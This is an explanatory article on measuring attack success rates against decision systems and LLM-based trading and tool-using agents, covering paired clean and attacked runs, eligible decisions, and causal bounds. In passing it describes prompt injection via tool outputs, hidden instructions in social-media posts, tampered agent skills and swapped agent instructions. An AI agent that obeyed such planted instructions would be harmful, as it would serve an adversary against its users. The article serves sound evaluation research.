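# Measuring attack success over the decisions an adversary can flip

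## What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of cases that a tester counts as successful attacks. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the field that studies attacks on learning systems, use it to measure how often an adversary can get a decision system, such as a spam filter, an image classifier or an agent built on a language model, to do what the adversary wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the vocabulary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the term "integrity violation" for attacks that force a system to work against its intended purpose and produce outputs that serve the adversary's purpose.

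### The same day, run twice

Suppose a system reads prices, news articles and social-media posts every day and answers buy, sell or hold. An adversary who wants it to buy adds a false story to the articles, and the system buys. This doesn't show that the story had any effect, because the system might have bought anyway. To find out, a tester has to run the system twice on the same day's data, once with the story and once without it.

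The clean run is the run without the attack, and the attacked run is the run on the same case with the attack present. The target is the decision the adversary wants, here "buy". A flip is a change from a non-target decision in the clean run to the target in the attacked run, as when the system holds in the clean run but buys when given the false story. Only some days have an eligible decision, meaning one whose clean run does not already produce the target. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on trading agents, calls these "flippable decisions". A decision can be eligible even if no attack could flip it.

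The baseline target rate is the share of cases in which the clean run already gives the target. Suppose a tester covers 100 days and the clean system buys on 40 of them. The baseline target rate is 40%, and 60 decisions are eligible. With the false story in place, the (invented) results look like this:

| Clean run | Attacked run ends in "buy" | Attacked run ends in "sell" or "hold" | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
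| "Buy" | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| "Sell" or "hold" | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| All days | 58 | 42 | 100 |

The attacked system buys on 58 days out of 100. Its all-case target rate, the share of all attacked runs that end in the target whatever the clean run gave, is therefore 58%. The clean system also bought on 38 of those days, so the story flipped 20 decisions. The conditional ASR is flips divided by eligible decisions, here 20 out of 60, or 33%. Dividing the 20 flips by all 100 days instead gives 20%. A paper could report 58%, 33% or 20% as its "attack success rate", and each would be arithmetically correct. If no part of the system ever read the story, the all-case target rate would still be 40%, while the two rates based on flips would be zero, provided the system gives the same answer every time, which real systems do not always do.

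This problem predates language models. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) attacked image classifiers using every wrong label as a target and took the easiest one as the "best case". They noted in passing that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, the best-case attack needs no change in 20% of cases, because the classifier is already wrong. In a footnote to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) noted that researchers often require the model to classify the original input correctly, but that this requirement varies across papers, and some accept any altered input that the model classifies differently from the original. Under the loosest of these rules, taken literally, an attack that corrects the model's error would count as a success.

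### Targeted and untargeted attacks

The adversary who wants "buy" is running a targeted attack. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong decision. For some systems, only one direction of error is useful to an adversary. Carlini and colleagues point out that people who defend a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign.

An untargeted attack flips a correct decision to a wrong one, so the tester needs an answer key to measure it, and a decision is eligible only if the system gets it right in the clean run. For a targeted attack, the tester doesn't need an answer key, because each decision is compared only with the attacker's target, such as "buy". This is convenient for a trading system, since nobody knows on the day whether buying is right.

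The same day can therefore be eligible for one adversary but not the other. If the right answer is "hold" and the clean system sells, the day is ineligible for an adversary who wants any mistake, because the system has already made one. It is still eligible for an adversary who wants the system to buy.

An untargeted attack is also easier than a targeted one. Carlini and Wagner describe it as, in effect, running a targeted attack against every possible target and keeping the closest result. A decision that matches a wrong target is also a wrong decision, so over the same attacked runs the untargeted count is always at least as large as the targeted count. *DecisionRobust* (2026) is a benchmark for typed decision models, which return a probability, an option or a level from a fixed set instead of free text. For attacks that inject text into the input, it reports a "flip ASR" for any incorrect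 decision and a "target ASR" for decisions that match the adversary's choice, both over the same denominator. *JevAdvBench* (2026), which tests the same type of model, gives the reason for keeping the two apart: counting only the adversary's chosen decision "separates manipulation from confusion". Garbling an input may turn many correct decisions into wrong ones without letting the adversary choose which wrong decisions the model makes.

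*Decision Hijacking* (2026) studies prompt injection, in which an adversary plants instructions in material the model reads. Its "action-flip rate" includes any change from the clean action, even a change to something the adversary did not ask for. If the adversary wanted "buy" and the false story turns a "hold" into a "sell", that is an action flip but not a flip to the target, and the adversary has gained nothing.

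### What the adversary may do

A success rate also depends on the threat model, which specifies what the adversary wants, knows and can alter, and how many attempts it gets. Carlini and colleagues name goals, knowledge and capabilities as its usual parts, and argue that without a threat model, a claim about a defence is often either impossible or trivially easy to falsify. A threat model for the trading system might be that the adversary wants a "buy" decision, knows which news sites the system reads but nothing about the model inside it, can replace one article in ten, and can publish one version of the story a day.

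Changing any of these terms changes what the rate measures. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, in which the adversary knows everything about the system, from black-box attacks, in which the adversary knows little or nothing and can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Adversaries also differ in what they can alter. Someone who can rewrite the instructions of the system's risk manager has a kind of access that someone who can only write false news lacks, however convincing the news is.

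The success rate depends on how many attempts the adversary is allowed and how they are counted. Suppose the adversary may try three versions of the story each day, and on each of ten days exactly one version works. The adversary gets the wanted decision on all ten days, but only ten of the thirty attempts succeed. *DecisionRobust* reports both one rate that credits an input if any altered version of it succeeds and another that counts every version separately. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that the name "attack success rate" is misleading for this reason. The name suggests the share of attacks that succeed, but the figure reflects the share of the adversary's goals that are met, and a tester can raise it by making a goal easier to meet.

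### What counts as one case

In image classification, a case is one input and one answer, so cases are easy to count. A sequential system makes many decisions, each of which affects the next. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey of attacks on machine learning, describes the standard setting from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action, trying to collect as much reward as possible over time. A complete run is called an episode. A case in this setting might be either a single step or a whole episode.

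An adversary can change an agent's actions at individual steps without making it fail the episode. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes attacks that alter what an agent observes, aiming to change its actions and thereby spoil the whole task. The paper reports that one earlier attack had to disturb about 120 states in each episode before the agent's performance suffered. Each such episode counts as about 120 cases if the success rate is measured over steps, but as one case if it is measured over episodes.

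Sometimes the adversary targets the state an agent ends up in rather than a single decision. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) describes an "enchanting attack", in which the adversary tries to bring the agent to a chosen state after a given number of steps. A planning algorithm finds actions that lead there, and the adversary disturbs the agent's observations at each step to induce the planned action. Getting the agent to take some of these actions does little for the adversary if the agent never reaches the chosen state.

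Comparing clean and attacked runs step by step is also difficult because an attack that changes one decision can change the cases that follow. If the false story makes the trading system buy on Monday, then on Tuesday the attacked system owns the stock and the clean system does not.

The word "step" also has more than one meaning. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), which examines the records of agents that write software, counts each thought, action and result as a separate step, whereas the earlier work from which it borrows the scheme counts all three together as one iteration. The same record can have about three times as many steps under the finer count, and any rate per step would have a correspondingly larger denominator.

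A case can also span more than one session. In *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026), an agent leaves a file in one session and uses it in a later one, and the harm occurs only then. The tester counts a success only when the specific harmful consequence happens. Storing the malicious content does not count, though someone who looked only at the earlier session might have called it a success.

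In a multi-agent system, several agents contribute to one decision, so an evaluator has to choose whose answer to count. Vassilev and colleagues' glossary defines an agent as a program that interacts with its environment, receives information and takes self-directed actions towards a goal set by someone else. Suppose the trading system has three agents, which read prices, news and social media respectively and then decide by majority vote. Over a month of 20 trading days, they produce 60 individual answers, 20 group decisions and one monthly result. An attack on the news agent could change that agent's answer every day, but the other two agents could still outvote it on most days.

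Published definitions measure success at different levels. In *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025), the adversary manipulates one agent, but success depends on the group's output, which is the answer both agents agree on if there are two, or the majority vote after the last round of discussion if there are more. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) also applies the distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks to the group's output. A manager agent combines the agents' responses, and the adversary wants the combined answer either to match a chosen one (targeted) or to differ from the correct one (untargeted). In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) count an attack as successful if either the system converges on the adversary's outcome or a majority of the agents adopt the adversary's opinion. The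 second can happen without the first, since a manager agent might overrule a majority that the adversary has won over.

An attack can also flip the group's decision without changing any honest agent's mind. Suppose that the three trading agents, left alone, would vote buy, hold and hold, and that the adversary takes control of one of the two that would hold and makes it vote to buy. The vote is now two to one for buying. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (2026) proposes a defence that drops the votes of agents the system has identified as malicious before counting the rest. In this example, that leaves one vote for buying and one for holding, so whether the attack succeeded depends on whose votes make up "the group's answer" and on how the system breaks ties.

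One way to avoid these ambiguities is to treat a complete run of the whole system as the case, as *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) does in comparing single-agent and multi-agent web systems. Its unit is a "trial", one end-to-end execution against one attack scenario. A script checks for the attack's real effect, for instance whether the targeted information appeared in the adversary's logs. Success can still be partial, so the paper reports a strict rate that counts only full leaks and an inclusive rate that also counts partial ones.

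Repeating a run does not create another independent case. *DetourBench* (2026), which measures how efficiently agents complete tasks and involves no adversary, compares models on 25 tasks. It treats the task as the unit of comparison and uses repeated runs only to show how much results vary within a task. It explicitly does not count them as 75 independent samples.

### Three questions about a reported rate

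To interpret an attack success rate, a reader first needs to know which cases are in the denominator. Two figures for the same experiment can have different denominators. *JevBreak* (2026), another test of typed decision models, measures attack success only on the records that each model answers correctly without an attack, but measures accuracy under attack on all 240 records.

The all-case target rate depends on the baseline. For example, one trading system might buy on 10 out of 100 clean days and another on 70. If an attack flips a third of the eligible decisions on each system to "buy" and leaves every existing "buy" unchanged, the all-case target rate is 40% for the first system and 80% for the second, while the conditional ASR is 33% for both.

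Chouldechova and colleagues use an example from medicine to explain when two figures can be compared. Suppose researchers compared the three-year survival rate under an old treatment with the two-year survival rate under a new one. Nobody would accept the result as evidence that the new treatment is better, however many patients the researchers had enrolled.

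## Theory: what the rate over eligible decisions estimates

A count of 20 flips on 100 days describes only those 100 days. People who quote the figure usually want to know more, such as how often the attack would work on untested days. Chouldechova and colleagues use the statistical distinction between an estimate, which is the number computed from the runs at hand, and an estimand, which is the quantity in a wider population that the estimate is supposed to approximate. In their scheme, a threat model determines the estimand by specifying what counts as success, how the adversary's goals are distributed, and under what conditions the adversary works.

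The conditional ASR estimates the probability that the attacked run gives the target, given that the clean run does not. The all-case target rate estimates the unconditional probability that the attacked run gives the target.

### Four outcomes for each pair of runs

Any set of paired runs sorts into four cells, as the 100 trading days did earlier. Suppose a tester covers another 100 decisions and finds this:

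| | Attacked run gives the target | Attacked run gives something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run gives the target | 35 (kept) | 5 (lost) | 40 |
| Clean run gives something else | 15 (flipped) | 45 (unmoved) | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The baseline target rate is 40% and the all-case target rate is 50%, a net change of 10 percentage points. Flips make up 15% of all cases, and the conditional ASR is 15 out of 60, or 25%.

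Three numbers are enough to rebuild the whole table. Write *b* for the baseline target rate, *c* for the conditional ASR and *l* for the share of clean-target cases that the attack pushes away from the target (here 5 out of 40, or 12.5%). A share *b* of all cases starts on the target, and 1 − *l* of those stay there. The remaining 1 − *b* start elsewhere, and *c* of those move to the target. So

all-case target rate = *b*(1 − *l*) + (1 − *b*)*c*

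and, after subtracting *b*,

net change = (1 − *b*)*c* − *bl*.

The term (1 − *b*)*c* is flips as a share of all cases, and *bl* is losses as a share of all cases. With the numbers above, the all-case rate is 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50, and the net change is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10.

A reader who has only the net change might try to recover the conditional ASR by dividing by the eligible share, 1 − *b*. The result is the adjusted net change:

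net change / (1 − *b*) = *c* − *l* × *b*/(1 − *b*).

In the example this is 10 out of 60, or 16.7%, against a true conditional ASR of 25%. The 8.3-point shortfall is the five lost decisions divided by the 60 eligible ones. The two figures agree only when the attack loses no decisions (*l* = 0). Otherwise the adjusted figure is too low, and the error grows quickly with the baseline because the multiplier *b*/(1 − *b*) grows quickly. If an attack loses 5% of the clean-target cases, the shortfall is about 1 point at a baseline of 20% and 20 points at a baseline of 80%.

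### Attacks that push decisions away from the target

An attack designed to produce "buy" can also turn a "buy" into something else. In one attack that Na and colleagues tested, they replaced the instructions of the agent that proposes trades with a contrarian objective, which reverses the decision that the evidence would otherwise support. The clean system bought on 122 of their 305 asset-days (one asset on one trading day) and sold on 80. A perfect reversal would turn all 80 sells into buys, a 100% success rate over those days for an adversary who wants "buy". It would also turn all 122 buys into sells, so if the holds stayed the same, the system would buy on 42 fewer asset-days than before.

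The real attack was much weaker than that, but the experiment produced the same kind of result elsewhere. With agents built on Qwen3 language models, an attack on the analyst that reads market prices had a conditional ASR of 40.4% in one design and 51.8% in another, both for the target "buy", yet the net change was negative in both. The clean systems already bought on most days, which left only 48 and 58 eligible decisions, so those rates amount to about 19 and 30 flips. Slightly more losses than that, among as many as 250 or so clean buys, are enough to make the net change negative.

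The relevant figure depends on how the adversary benefits. An adversary who profits a little from every extra purchase cares about the net change, and would do better not to attack if that change is negative. The conditional ASR matters more when the adversary needs the system to buy on one particular day when it otherwise wouldn't.

The same arithmetic applies to untargeted attacks, where *b* is the clean error rate, the net change is the drop in accuracy, and a "loss" is a mistake that the attack corrects. A paper that reports only accuracy before and after an attack therefore gives only the rate of new mistakes minus the rate of corrected ones.

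### What two totals can establish

Suppose the tester never paired the runs. The clean system faced one set of 100 decisions and the attacked system faced another, comparable set, and the targets came to 40 and 50. The tester then knows the totals in the margins of the table and nothing about the four cells inside. Very different tables fit:

| How the 40 became 50 | Flipped | Lost | Conditional ASR |
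|---|---|---|---|
| The attack lost nothing | 10 | 0 | 16.7% |
| The worked example | 15 | 5 | 25% |
| Clean and attacked outcomes were unrelated | 30 | 20 | 50% |
| The attack lost every clean-target decision | 50 | 40 | 83.3% |

In *Probabilities of causation*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (1999) studied the general form of this problem. He began from a legal standard, under which a plaintiff wins if it is "more probable than not" that the defendant's action caused the damage. He then formally defined the probability that one event was a necessary cause of another, a sufficient cause, or both. Tian and Pearl (2000), in a paper also called *Probabilities of causation*, worked out how much we can learn about each of these probabilities from data.

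The conditional ASR matches the probability of sufficiency. In Tian and Pearl's example from epidemiology, this is the probability that a healthy person who was not exposed to a risk would have fallen ill if exposed. If we replace the exposure with the attack and the illness with the target, it becomes the probability that a decision that did not go to the target in the clean run would have done so under attack.

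The other two quantities can also be computed from the table of paired runs. The probability that the attack is both necessary and sufficient is flips as a share of all cases, 15%. The probability of necessity is the share of attacked runs ending in the target decision that would not have ended in it without the attack, which is 15 out of 50, or 30%. An investigator who finds that a trading system bought on a day when someone had planted a false story would want the probability of necessity, because it is the chance that the system would not have bought without the story. The conditional ASR of 25% does not measure this.

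From totals alone, the probability of sufficiency can lie anywhere in a range. With a clean target rate *p*₀ and an attacked target rate *p*₁, Tian and Pearl's bounds are

max(0, *p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀) ≤ probability of sufficiency ≤ min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀).

For rates of 40% and 50%, the range runs from 16.7% to 83.3%, the top and bottom rows of the table above. Tian and Pearl prove that these bounds are sharp, so nobody can narrow them without adding an assumption. The bounds already assume exogeneity, which means that whether a case is attacked is independent of how it would respond. A tester can ensure this by choosing at random which cases to attack.

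Tian and Pearl get a single number by adding monotonicity, the assumption that the attack never turns a target into a non-target. Epidemiologists call this "no prevention" because it means that exposure protects nobody. Under this assumption, the answer is the lower end of the range, which is the adjusted net change. Tian and Pearl also show that the adjusted net change is still a lower bound if monotonicity fails. This agrees with the identity above, in which any losses make the adjusted net change smaller than *c*.

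The missing pairs matter much more when the baseline is high. If the clean system gives the target in 5% of cases and the attacked system in 20%, the bounds run from 15.8% to 21.1%, which is narrow enough for most readers. Few decisions start at the target, so losses among them can offset only a few flips. At a baseline of 40%, the same calculation gives bounds so wide that they are nearly useless.

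Researchers have looked for alternatives to assuming monotonicity. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) develops estimators that assume either monotonicity or conditional independence, and notes that both assumptions may fail in practice.

### Voters and viewers

Economists arrived at the same quantity by studying how television affects voting. Between October 1996 and November 2000, Fox News, a conservative news channel, joined the cable programming in 20% of US towns. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, compared votes across 9,256 towns and found that Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points where the channel was available. This gain is a kind of net change over everyone who voted in those towns, including people who never watched the channel and people who would have voted Republican anyway.

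They estimated the share of the audience that the channel had convinced, which they called the persuasion rate. They divided the shift in votes by the extra share of residents who watched because cable carried the channel, and by the share who were not already Republican voters, with a correction for turnout. The rate was between 3% and 8% when the audience was everyone who recalled watching in the past week, and between 11% and 28% when it was only people whose diaries showed at least half an hour of continuous viewing. Both calculations use the same shift in votes but different denominators.

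In one of the field experiments they re-analysed, conducted in New Haven in 1998, turnout was 42.2% among control households and 46.3% among households assigned a visit from a canvasser. Canvassers reached only 27.0% of the households assigned to them, so dividing the 4.1-point difference by 0.27 gives an increase of about 15 points among the people reached. But 42.2% of people would have voted without a visit. Dividing again by 0.578, the share left to convince, gives a persuasion rate of 26.3%.

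According to *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024), the persuasion rate has become a standard metric for comparing persuasion across settings, and surveys of the field compile estimates from many studies.

Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, defined the persuasion rate formally. Let *Y*(1) be 1 if a person would take the desired action after receiving the message, and let *Y*(0) be 1 if the person would take it without the message. The persuasion rate is the probability that *Y*(1) = 1 given that *Y*(0) = 0. Conditioning on *Y*(0) = 0 rules out "preaching to the converted". The conditional ASR has the same estimand, with different variable names. Jun and Lee's first lemma is the identity from earlier in this section. Under monotonicity, the persuasion rate equals the average effect of the message divided by the share of people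 with *Y*(0) = 0. For Fox News, monotonicity means that watching the channel did not dissuade anyone who would otherwise have voted Republican.

They also found a flaw in the older formula. When people differ from one another, it may not give a proper probability for any group, and the approximation used in practice can exceed one. This is because the formula uses the effect among people whose exposure changed but the share already converted among everybody. The same mistake is easy to make with attacks, where the flips and the eligible decisions have to come from the same set of cases. Suppose a planted story reaches the trading system on 20 days out of 100, the clean system would not have bought on any of those 20, and the story flips all 20 decisions. The effect among the days reached is 100%. Dividing it by 60%, the share of eligible decisions over all 100 days, gives a "success rate"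 of 167%.

Jun and Lee call a study "sharp" when everyone assigned the message receives it and nobody else does. An attack test is sharp if the tester inserts the false story directly into the model's input. If the tester instead posts the story on a website and waits for the system to find it, the test is not sharp, and the resulting rate mixes how often the story arrives with how well it works once it has arrived. This mixed rate is the right one for an adversary who can only post on websites, because a story that never arrives is a real failure, but it is a poor guide to how susceptible the model is to false news. Jun and Lee show that with no information about who received the message, data on assignment and outcomes give a lower bound for the persuasion rate but no upper bound below 100%.

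They also consider a choice that arises in any system with more than two options. Some people who don't vote Republican vote for somebody else, and some stay at home. A researcher can restrict the denominator to those who would have voted for somebody else. In a trading system, "hold" could correspond to staying at home. Na and colleagues restricted the denominator in a similar way for the contrarian attack, since a reversed "hold" is still a "hold". For the target "buy", that cut the denominator from 183 eligible days to the 80 on which the clean system sold. Their rate of 13.8% corresponds to 11 flips. If no "hold" turned into a "buy", the rate over all 183 days would be 6%.

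### Insects that die anyway

Entomologists met the problem long before. Some insects die during any test of a poison, treated or not, and counting all the dead would credit the poison with deaths it did not cause. Abbott (1925), in *A method of computing the effectiveness of an insecticide*, supplied the correction that researchers still use. In *Compatibility of insecticides and a phagostimulant with Ganaspis kimorum*, for instance, researchers put wasps in dishes with treated lids, counted the dead after 24 hours and applied Abbott's formula:

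adjusted mortality = (*M*ₜ − *M*꜀) / (100 − *M*꜀) × 100,

where *M*ₜ is the percentage that died in the treated group and *M*꜀ the percentage that died in the control group. With 50% dead in the treated group and 40% in the control group, the answer is 16.7%. It is the adjusted net change again.

A researcher who reads that figure as the share of would-be survivors that the poison killed has to assume monotonicity, meaning that the treatment saves no insect that would otherwise have died. This assumption is fairly safe for a poison but much less safe for a false story, which might look suspicious and stop the system from buying on a day when it otherwise would have. Reading the figure as the poison's power over all insects also requires assuming that the insects that were going to die anyway are as susceptible to the poison as the rest. The conditional ASR has the same limit, since it doesn't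 measure how strongly the attack acts on decisions that were already going the adversary's way.

Abbott's formula also leaves out the uncertainty in the control group. Rosenheim and Hoy (1989), in *Confidence intervals for the Abbott's formula correction of bioassay data*, objected to using the variance of the uncorrected mortality for the corrected figure, which makes the result look more reliable than it is. If the 40% baseline and the uncorrected 50% come from two separate sets of 100 independent decisions, the adjusted figure of 16.7% has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 8.3 points when the baseline is treated as exactly known, and 10.8 points when the baseline's uncertainty is included.

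### What pairing adds

*Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) states that the persuasion rate depends on the joint distribution of two outcomes that nobody ever observes together. An insect is either poisoned or left alone, and a voter lives through the 2000 election either with Fox News or without it, so we see only one outcome for each. All the assumptions in the work on voters and insects serve to make up for the unobserved outcome.

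A tester can run a software system on the same case twice, with and without the attack. The tester can then fill in all four cells, count the flips and losses, and check monotonicity instead of assuming it. In the worked example, pairing the runs replaces a range of 16.7% to 83.3% with an estimate of 25%. It also shows that 12.5% of the clean-target decisions moved away from the target.

Pairing also makes the estimate of the net change more precise, because comparing each day with itself cancels out most of the variation between easy and hard days. With separate sets of 100 independent decisions, the standard error of the 10-point change is 7.0 points, so chance alone could plausibly account for the change. With 100 pairs, the standard error falls to 4.4 points.

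The clean run must leave nothing behind that alters the attacked run, such as a stored note or a changed portfolio. The system must also give the same answer every time it receives the same input, since otherwise some decisions would change between the two runs even without an attack.

### The baseline decides which decisions remain

Dividing by eligible decisions doesn't make the rate independent of the baseline, because the baseline determines which decisions are eligible. In the framework of Chouldechova and colleagues, the tester sets the distribution of the adversary's goals before the test, whereas the cases counted in a conditional ASR depend partly on the system under test. In the experiment by Na and colleagues, one design had 250 eligible days for the target "buy" when built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 45 when built on Qwen3, from the same assets and the same three months, so the two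 rates describe largely different sets of days.

Na and colleagues propose that this selection explains one of their results. Their clean system, built on GPT-4.1, bought on 40.0% of days and sold on 26.2%. Three of their attacks were 2.7 to 5.8 points less successful when aimed at "buy" than at "sell". They suggest that when a system inclined to buy does not buy, it has stronger conviction, so its decision is harder to flip.

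Selection can equally work the other way. Suppose each day has a score, the scores follow a bell curve, and the system buys when the score is above zero. Suppose also that the attack adds half a standard deviation to every score. If the clean system buys on 16% of days, the attack flips 18% of the eligible decisions. If the clean system buys on 84% of days, the same attack flips 58% of them, because a larger share of the remaining days have scores just below zero. Na and colleagues' attack by a persuasive agent fits this pattern better, with 53.3% success for "buy" and 41.9% for "sell". A difference in conditional ASR between two baselines could therefore come from the attack, the selection or both, and telling them apart requires some measure of how close each decision was.

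### Eligible and reachable decisions

The adversary can't flip every eligible decision. For example, if a company has gone bankrupt, the threat model may not permit any false story that would make the system buy its shares. An eligible decision is reachable if at least one permitted attack would change it to the target. One reason to count only reachable decisions is that no permitted attack could have flipped the rest.

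Suppose that 60 decisions are eligible and the threat model permits two attacks. A false article flips 15 decisions and a false social-media post flips 12. The two attacks have three decisions in common, so 24 decisions are reachable, meaning that at least one attack flips them. The article's success rate is 25% over eligible decisions and 62.5% over reachable ones, while the post's rates are 20% and 50%. The article's rate is 1.25 times the post's with either denominator, so the choice of denominator does not affect how attacks on one system rank.

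The choice of denominator matters a great deal when measuring how vulnerable the system is. An adversary who has both attacks, and always uses one that works, flips all 24 reachable decisions. By definition, this adversary's rate over reachable decisions is 100% for any system with at least one reachable decision. If the developers improve the system until only 6 decisions are reachable, that rate is still 100%, while the rate over eligible decisions falls from 40% to 10%.

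The reachable denominator is also unstable. Nobody can try every attack that a threat model permits, so a tester counts a decision as reachable when one of the attacks tried so far has flipped it. If someone invents a third attack that flips six more decisions, the reachable total rises from 24 to 30 and the false article's rate drops from 62.5% to 50%, although neither the article nor the system has changed.

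Reachability is more useful as an explanation of the conditional ASR, which equals the share of eligible decisions that are reachable multiplied by the share of reachable decisions that this attack flips. For the false article, this is 40% × 62.5% = 25%. In a system that decides by vote, a tester can sometimes work out the reachable share from the votes alone. Na and colleagues tested a design in which three analysts vote and the majority wins. An adversary who controls one vote and wants "buy" can succeed only if at least one of the two honest analysts also votes to buy. At least one did on 44.6% of the eligible days, and false news articles flipped the decision on 44.2%. If the flipped days were all among those 44.6%, the attack flipped almost every decision it could, and its success rate mostly reflects how often the honest analysts disagreed with each other.

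In the same design, hidden instructions in social-media posts flipped 51.2% of eligible days, more than the 44.6% that one vote should have been able to win. One likely reason is that corrupting the social-media analyst leaves a different pair of honest voters, the price and news analysts, so the corrupted vote can flip a different set of days.

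## A survey of definitions: which cases benchmarks count

Benchmarks usually report a single success rate for each attack, so their designers must decide how to treat cases where the adversary gets the outcome it wants without an attack, and runs that produce no usable result. Published definitions differ on both points.

### From classifiers to agents

TextAttack, a 2020 software library for attacking language models, skips any input that the model already gets wrong. *JevAdvBench* follows the same rule, so both count only decisions that the model gets right before the attack.

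InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark for agents that use tools, hides instructions in the text a tool returns and checks whether the agent carries them out. Sometimes the agent's output is too malformed for the surrounding software to act on, so InjecAgent reports one success rate over all cases and another over valid outputs only. Neither rate takes into account what the agent does when the hidden instructions are absent.

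Leaving out the clean run matters little when the agent would rarely do what the adversary wants without an attack. For example, an agent asked to summarise product reviews does not normally unlock the front door. *S1-EC* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 300 InjecAgent tasks through Jev, a commercial typed decision model, which got every one right without an attack. With a baseline of zero, all cases are eligible, and the all-case target rate equals the conditional ASR.

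AgentDojo, another 2024 benchmark for agents that use tools, also measures attack success as the share of all attacked cases in which the agent carries out the adversary's goal. It separately reports how many of the user's tasks the agent completes without an attack. This is a baseline for usefulness, so subtracting it from the attack success rate would make no sense.

The baseline matters much more when a system picks from a short list, because it will often pick the adversary's option even without an attack. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?*, the experiment on manipulating one agent in a group, includes a "No Attack" row beside its rates, so a reader can at least subtract the baseline. The jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, reports a net change called the "resilience gap", which is the difference between a model's safety score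 on ordinary prompts and its score under attack.

### The definitions side by side

*DIBench* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate phone apps and have to choose one candidate from a list, such as a hotel or a product. The adversary controls only what a seller could normally publish, so the attack alters a candidate's title or picture but not the user's instruction. An attack succeeds if the agent selects the adversary's candidate in the attacked run but not in the paired clean run. Both runs use the same random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, and by default the tester repeats each pair ten times.

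This kind of pairing is still unusual for phone agents. Hu and colleagues compared nine security benchmarks, including their own, and found that three used paired evaluation.

Their definition uses the clean run only in the numerator. The denominator includes every attacked run, even those where the agent chose the adversary's candidate in the clean run, so the result is not a conditional ASR. Wang and colleagues do much the same for untargeted attacks. They count the tasks that the model gets right in the clean run and wrong under attack, then divide by the size of the whole test set.

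*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that people install to teach an agent a kind of task. The user's request is harmless, but the adversary tampers with the skill or the files around it. For each of 155 cases, a script checks what the agent produced for one specific unsafe behaviour. The main rate is the share of all cases in which the script finds that behaviour.

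The table applies these definitions to one invented set of results. In the clean run, 20 of 100 cases already have the outcome the adversary wants. The attack flips 32 of the other 80 to that outcome and 5 of the 20 away from it. All outputs are valid except where noted in the row.

| Definition | Numerator | Denominator | Treatment of the baseline | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextAttack | Right answers that become wrong | Inputs the clean model gets right | Leaves out existing mistakes | 32/80 = 40% |
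| *JevAdvBench* | Right answers that become wrong | Questions the clean model gets right, if the edit passes a review | Leaves out existing mistakes | 32/80 = 40% |
| *DecisionRobust* | Right answers that become wrong | Inputs the clean model gets right, if the attacked response is valid | Leaves out existing mistakes | 32/80 = 40% |
| Wang and colleagues | Right answers that become wrong | Whole test set | Counts existing mistakes as failed attacks | 32/100 = 32% |
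| Hu and colleagues | Runs that change to the adversary's candidate | All attacked runs | Counts existing choices of that candidate as failed attacks | 32/100 = 32% |
| InjecAgent (all cases), AgentDojo | Runs that carry out the adversary's goal | All attacked cases | None | 47/100 = 47% |
| Jin and colleagues, main rate | Runs with the unsafe behaviour | All attacked cases | None | 47/100 = 47% |
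| InjecAgent (valid outputs) | Runs that carry out the adversary's goal | Valid outputs | None | Depends on the invalid outputs |
| Jin and colleagues, second rate | Completed tasks with the unsafe behaviour | Completed tasks | None | Depends on the unfinished tasks |
| MLCommons | Change in the safety score | None | Subtracts it | 27 points |

### How existing mistakes lower a rate

In the notation of the previous section, dividing flips by all cases gives a rate of (1 − *b*)*c*, where *b* is the baseline and *c* is the conditional ASR. This rate cannot exceed 1 − *b*, so an attack on a system that is right 80% of the time cannot score above 80%, even if it flips every correct decision.

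This happened in one of Wang and colleagues' experiments. Their attack adds misleading evidence, but no commands, to the part of the input that outsiders can write, such as a ticket or a note. Jev answered 81% of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly in the clean run and none correctly under attack. The published ASR is 81%, although the attack flipped every decision that had been correct.

Readers can convert such a rate to a conditional ASR by dividing it by clean accuracy, if the paper gives it. On the 200 questions that include these 100, Jev's ASR of 70.5% and clean accuracy of 89% give a conditional ASR of 79%. Over the four benchmarks in the study, the average rises from 72% to 78%. The correction is largest for the least accurate systems. Kev-4B, an open model, had a lower ASR than Jev on the same questions, at 66%, but its clean accuracy was only 76%, so its conditional ASR is higher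 than Jev's, at 87%.

The choice of denominator depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who runs a service might want to know how many more wrong decisions an attack would cause per hundred requests, which Wang and colleagues' ASR measures directly. But it is a poor measure of how well a model resists attack, because it can fall when the model makes more mistakes without being attacked.

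Subtracting the drop in accuracy from this ASR gives the share of tasks on which the attack corrected a mistake. On WildGuardTest, a set of content-moderation tasks, Jev's accuracy fell by 64 points, from 96% to 32%, while the ASR was 65%, so the attack must have corrected a mistake on about 1% of the tasks.

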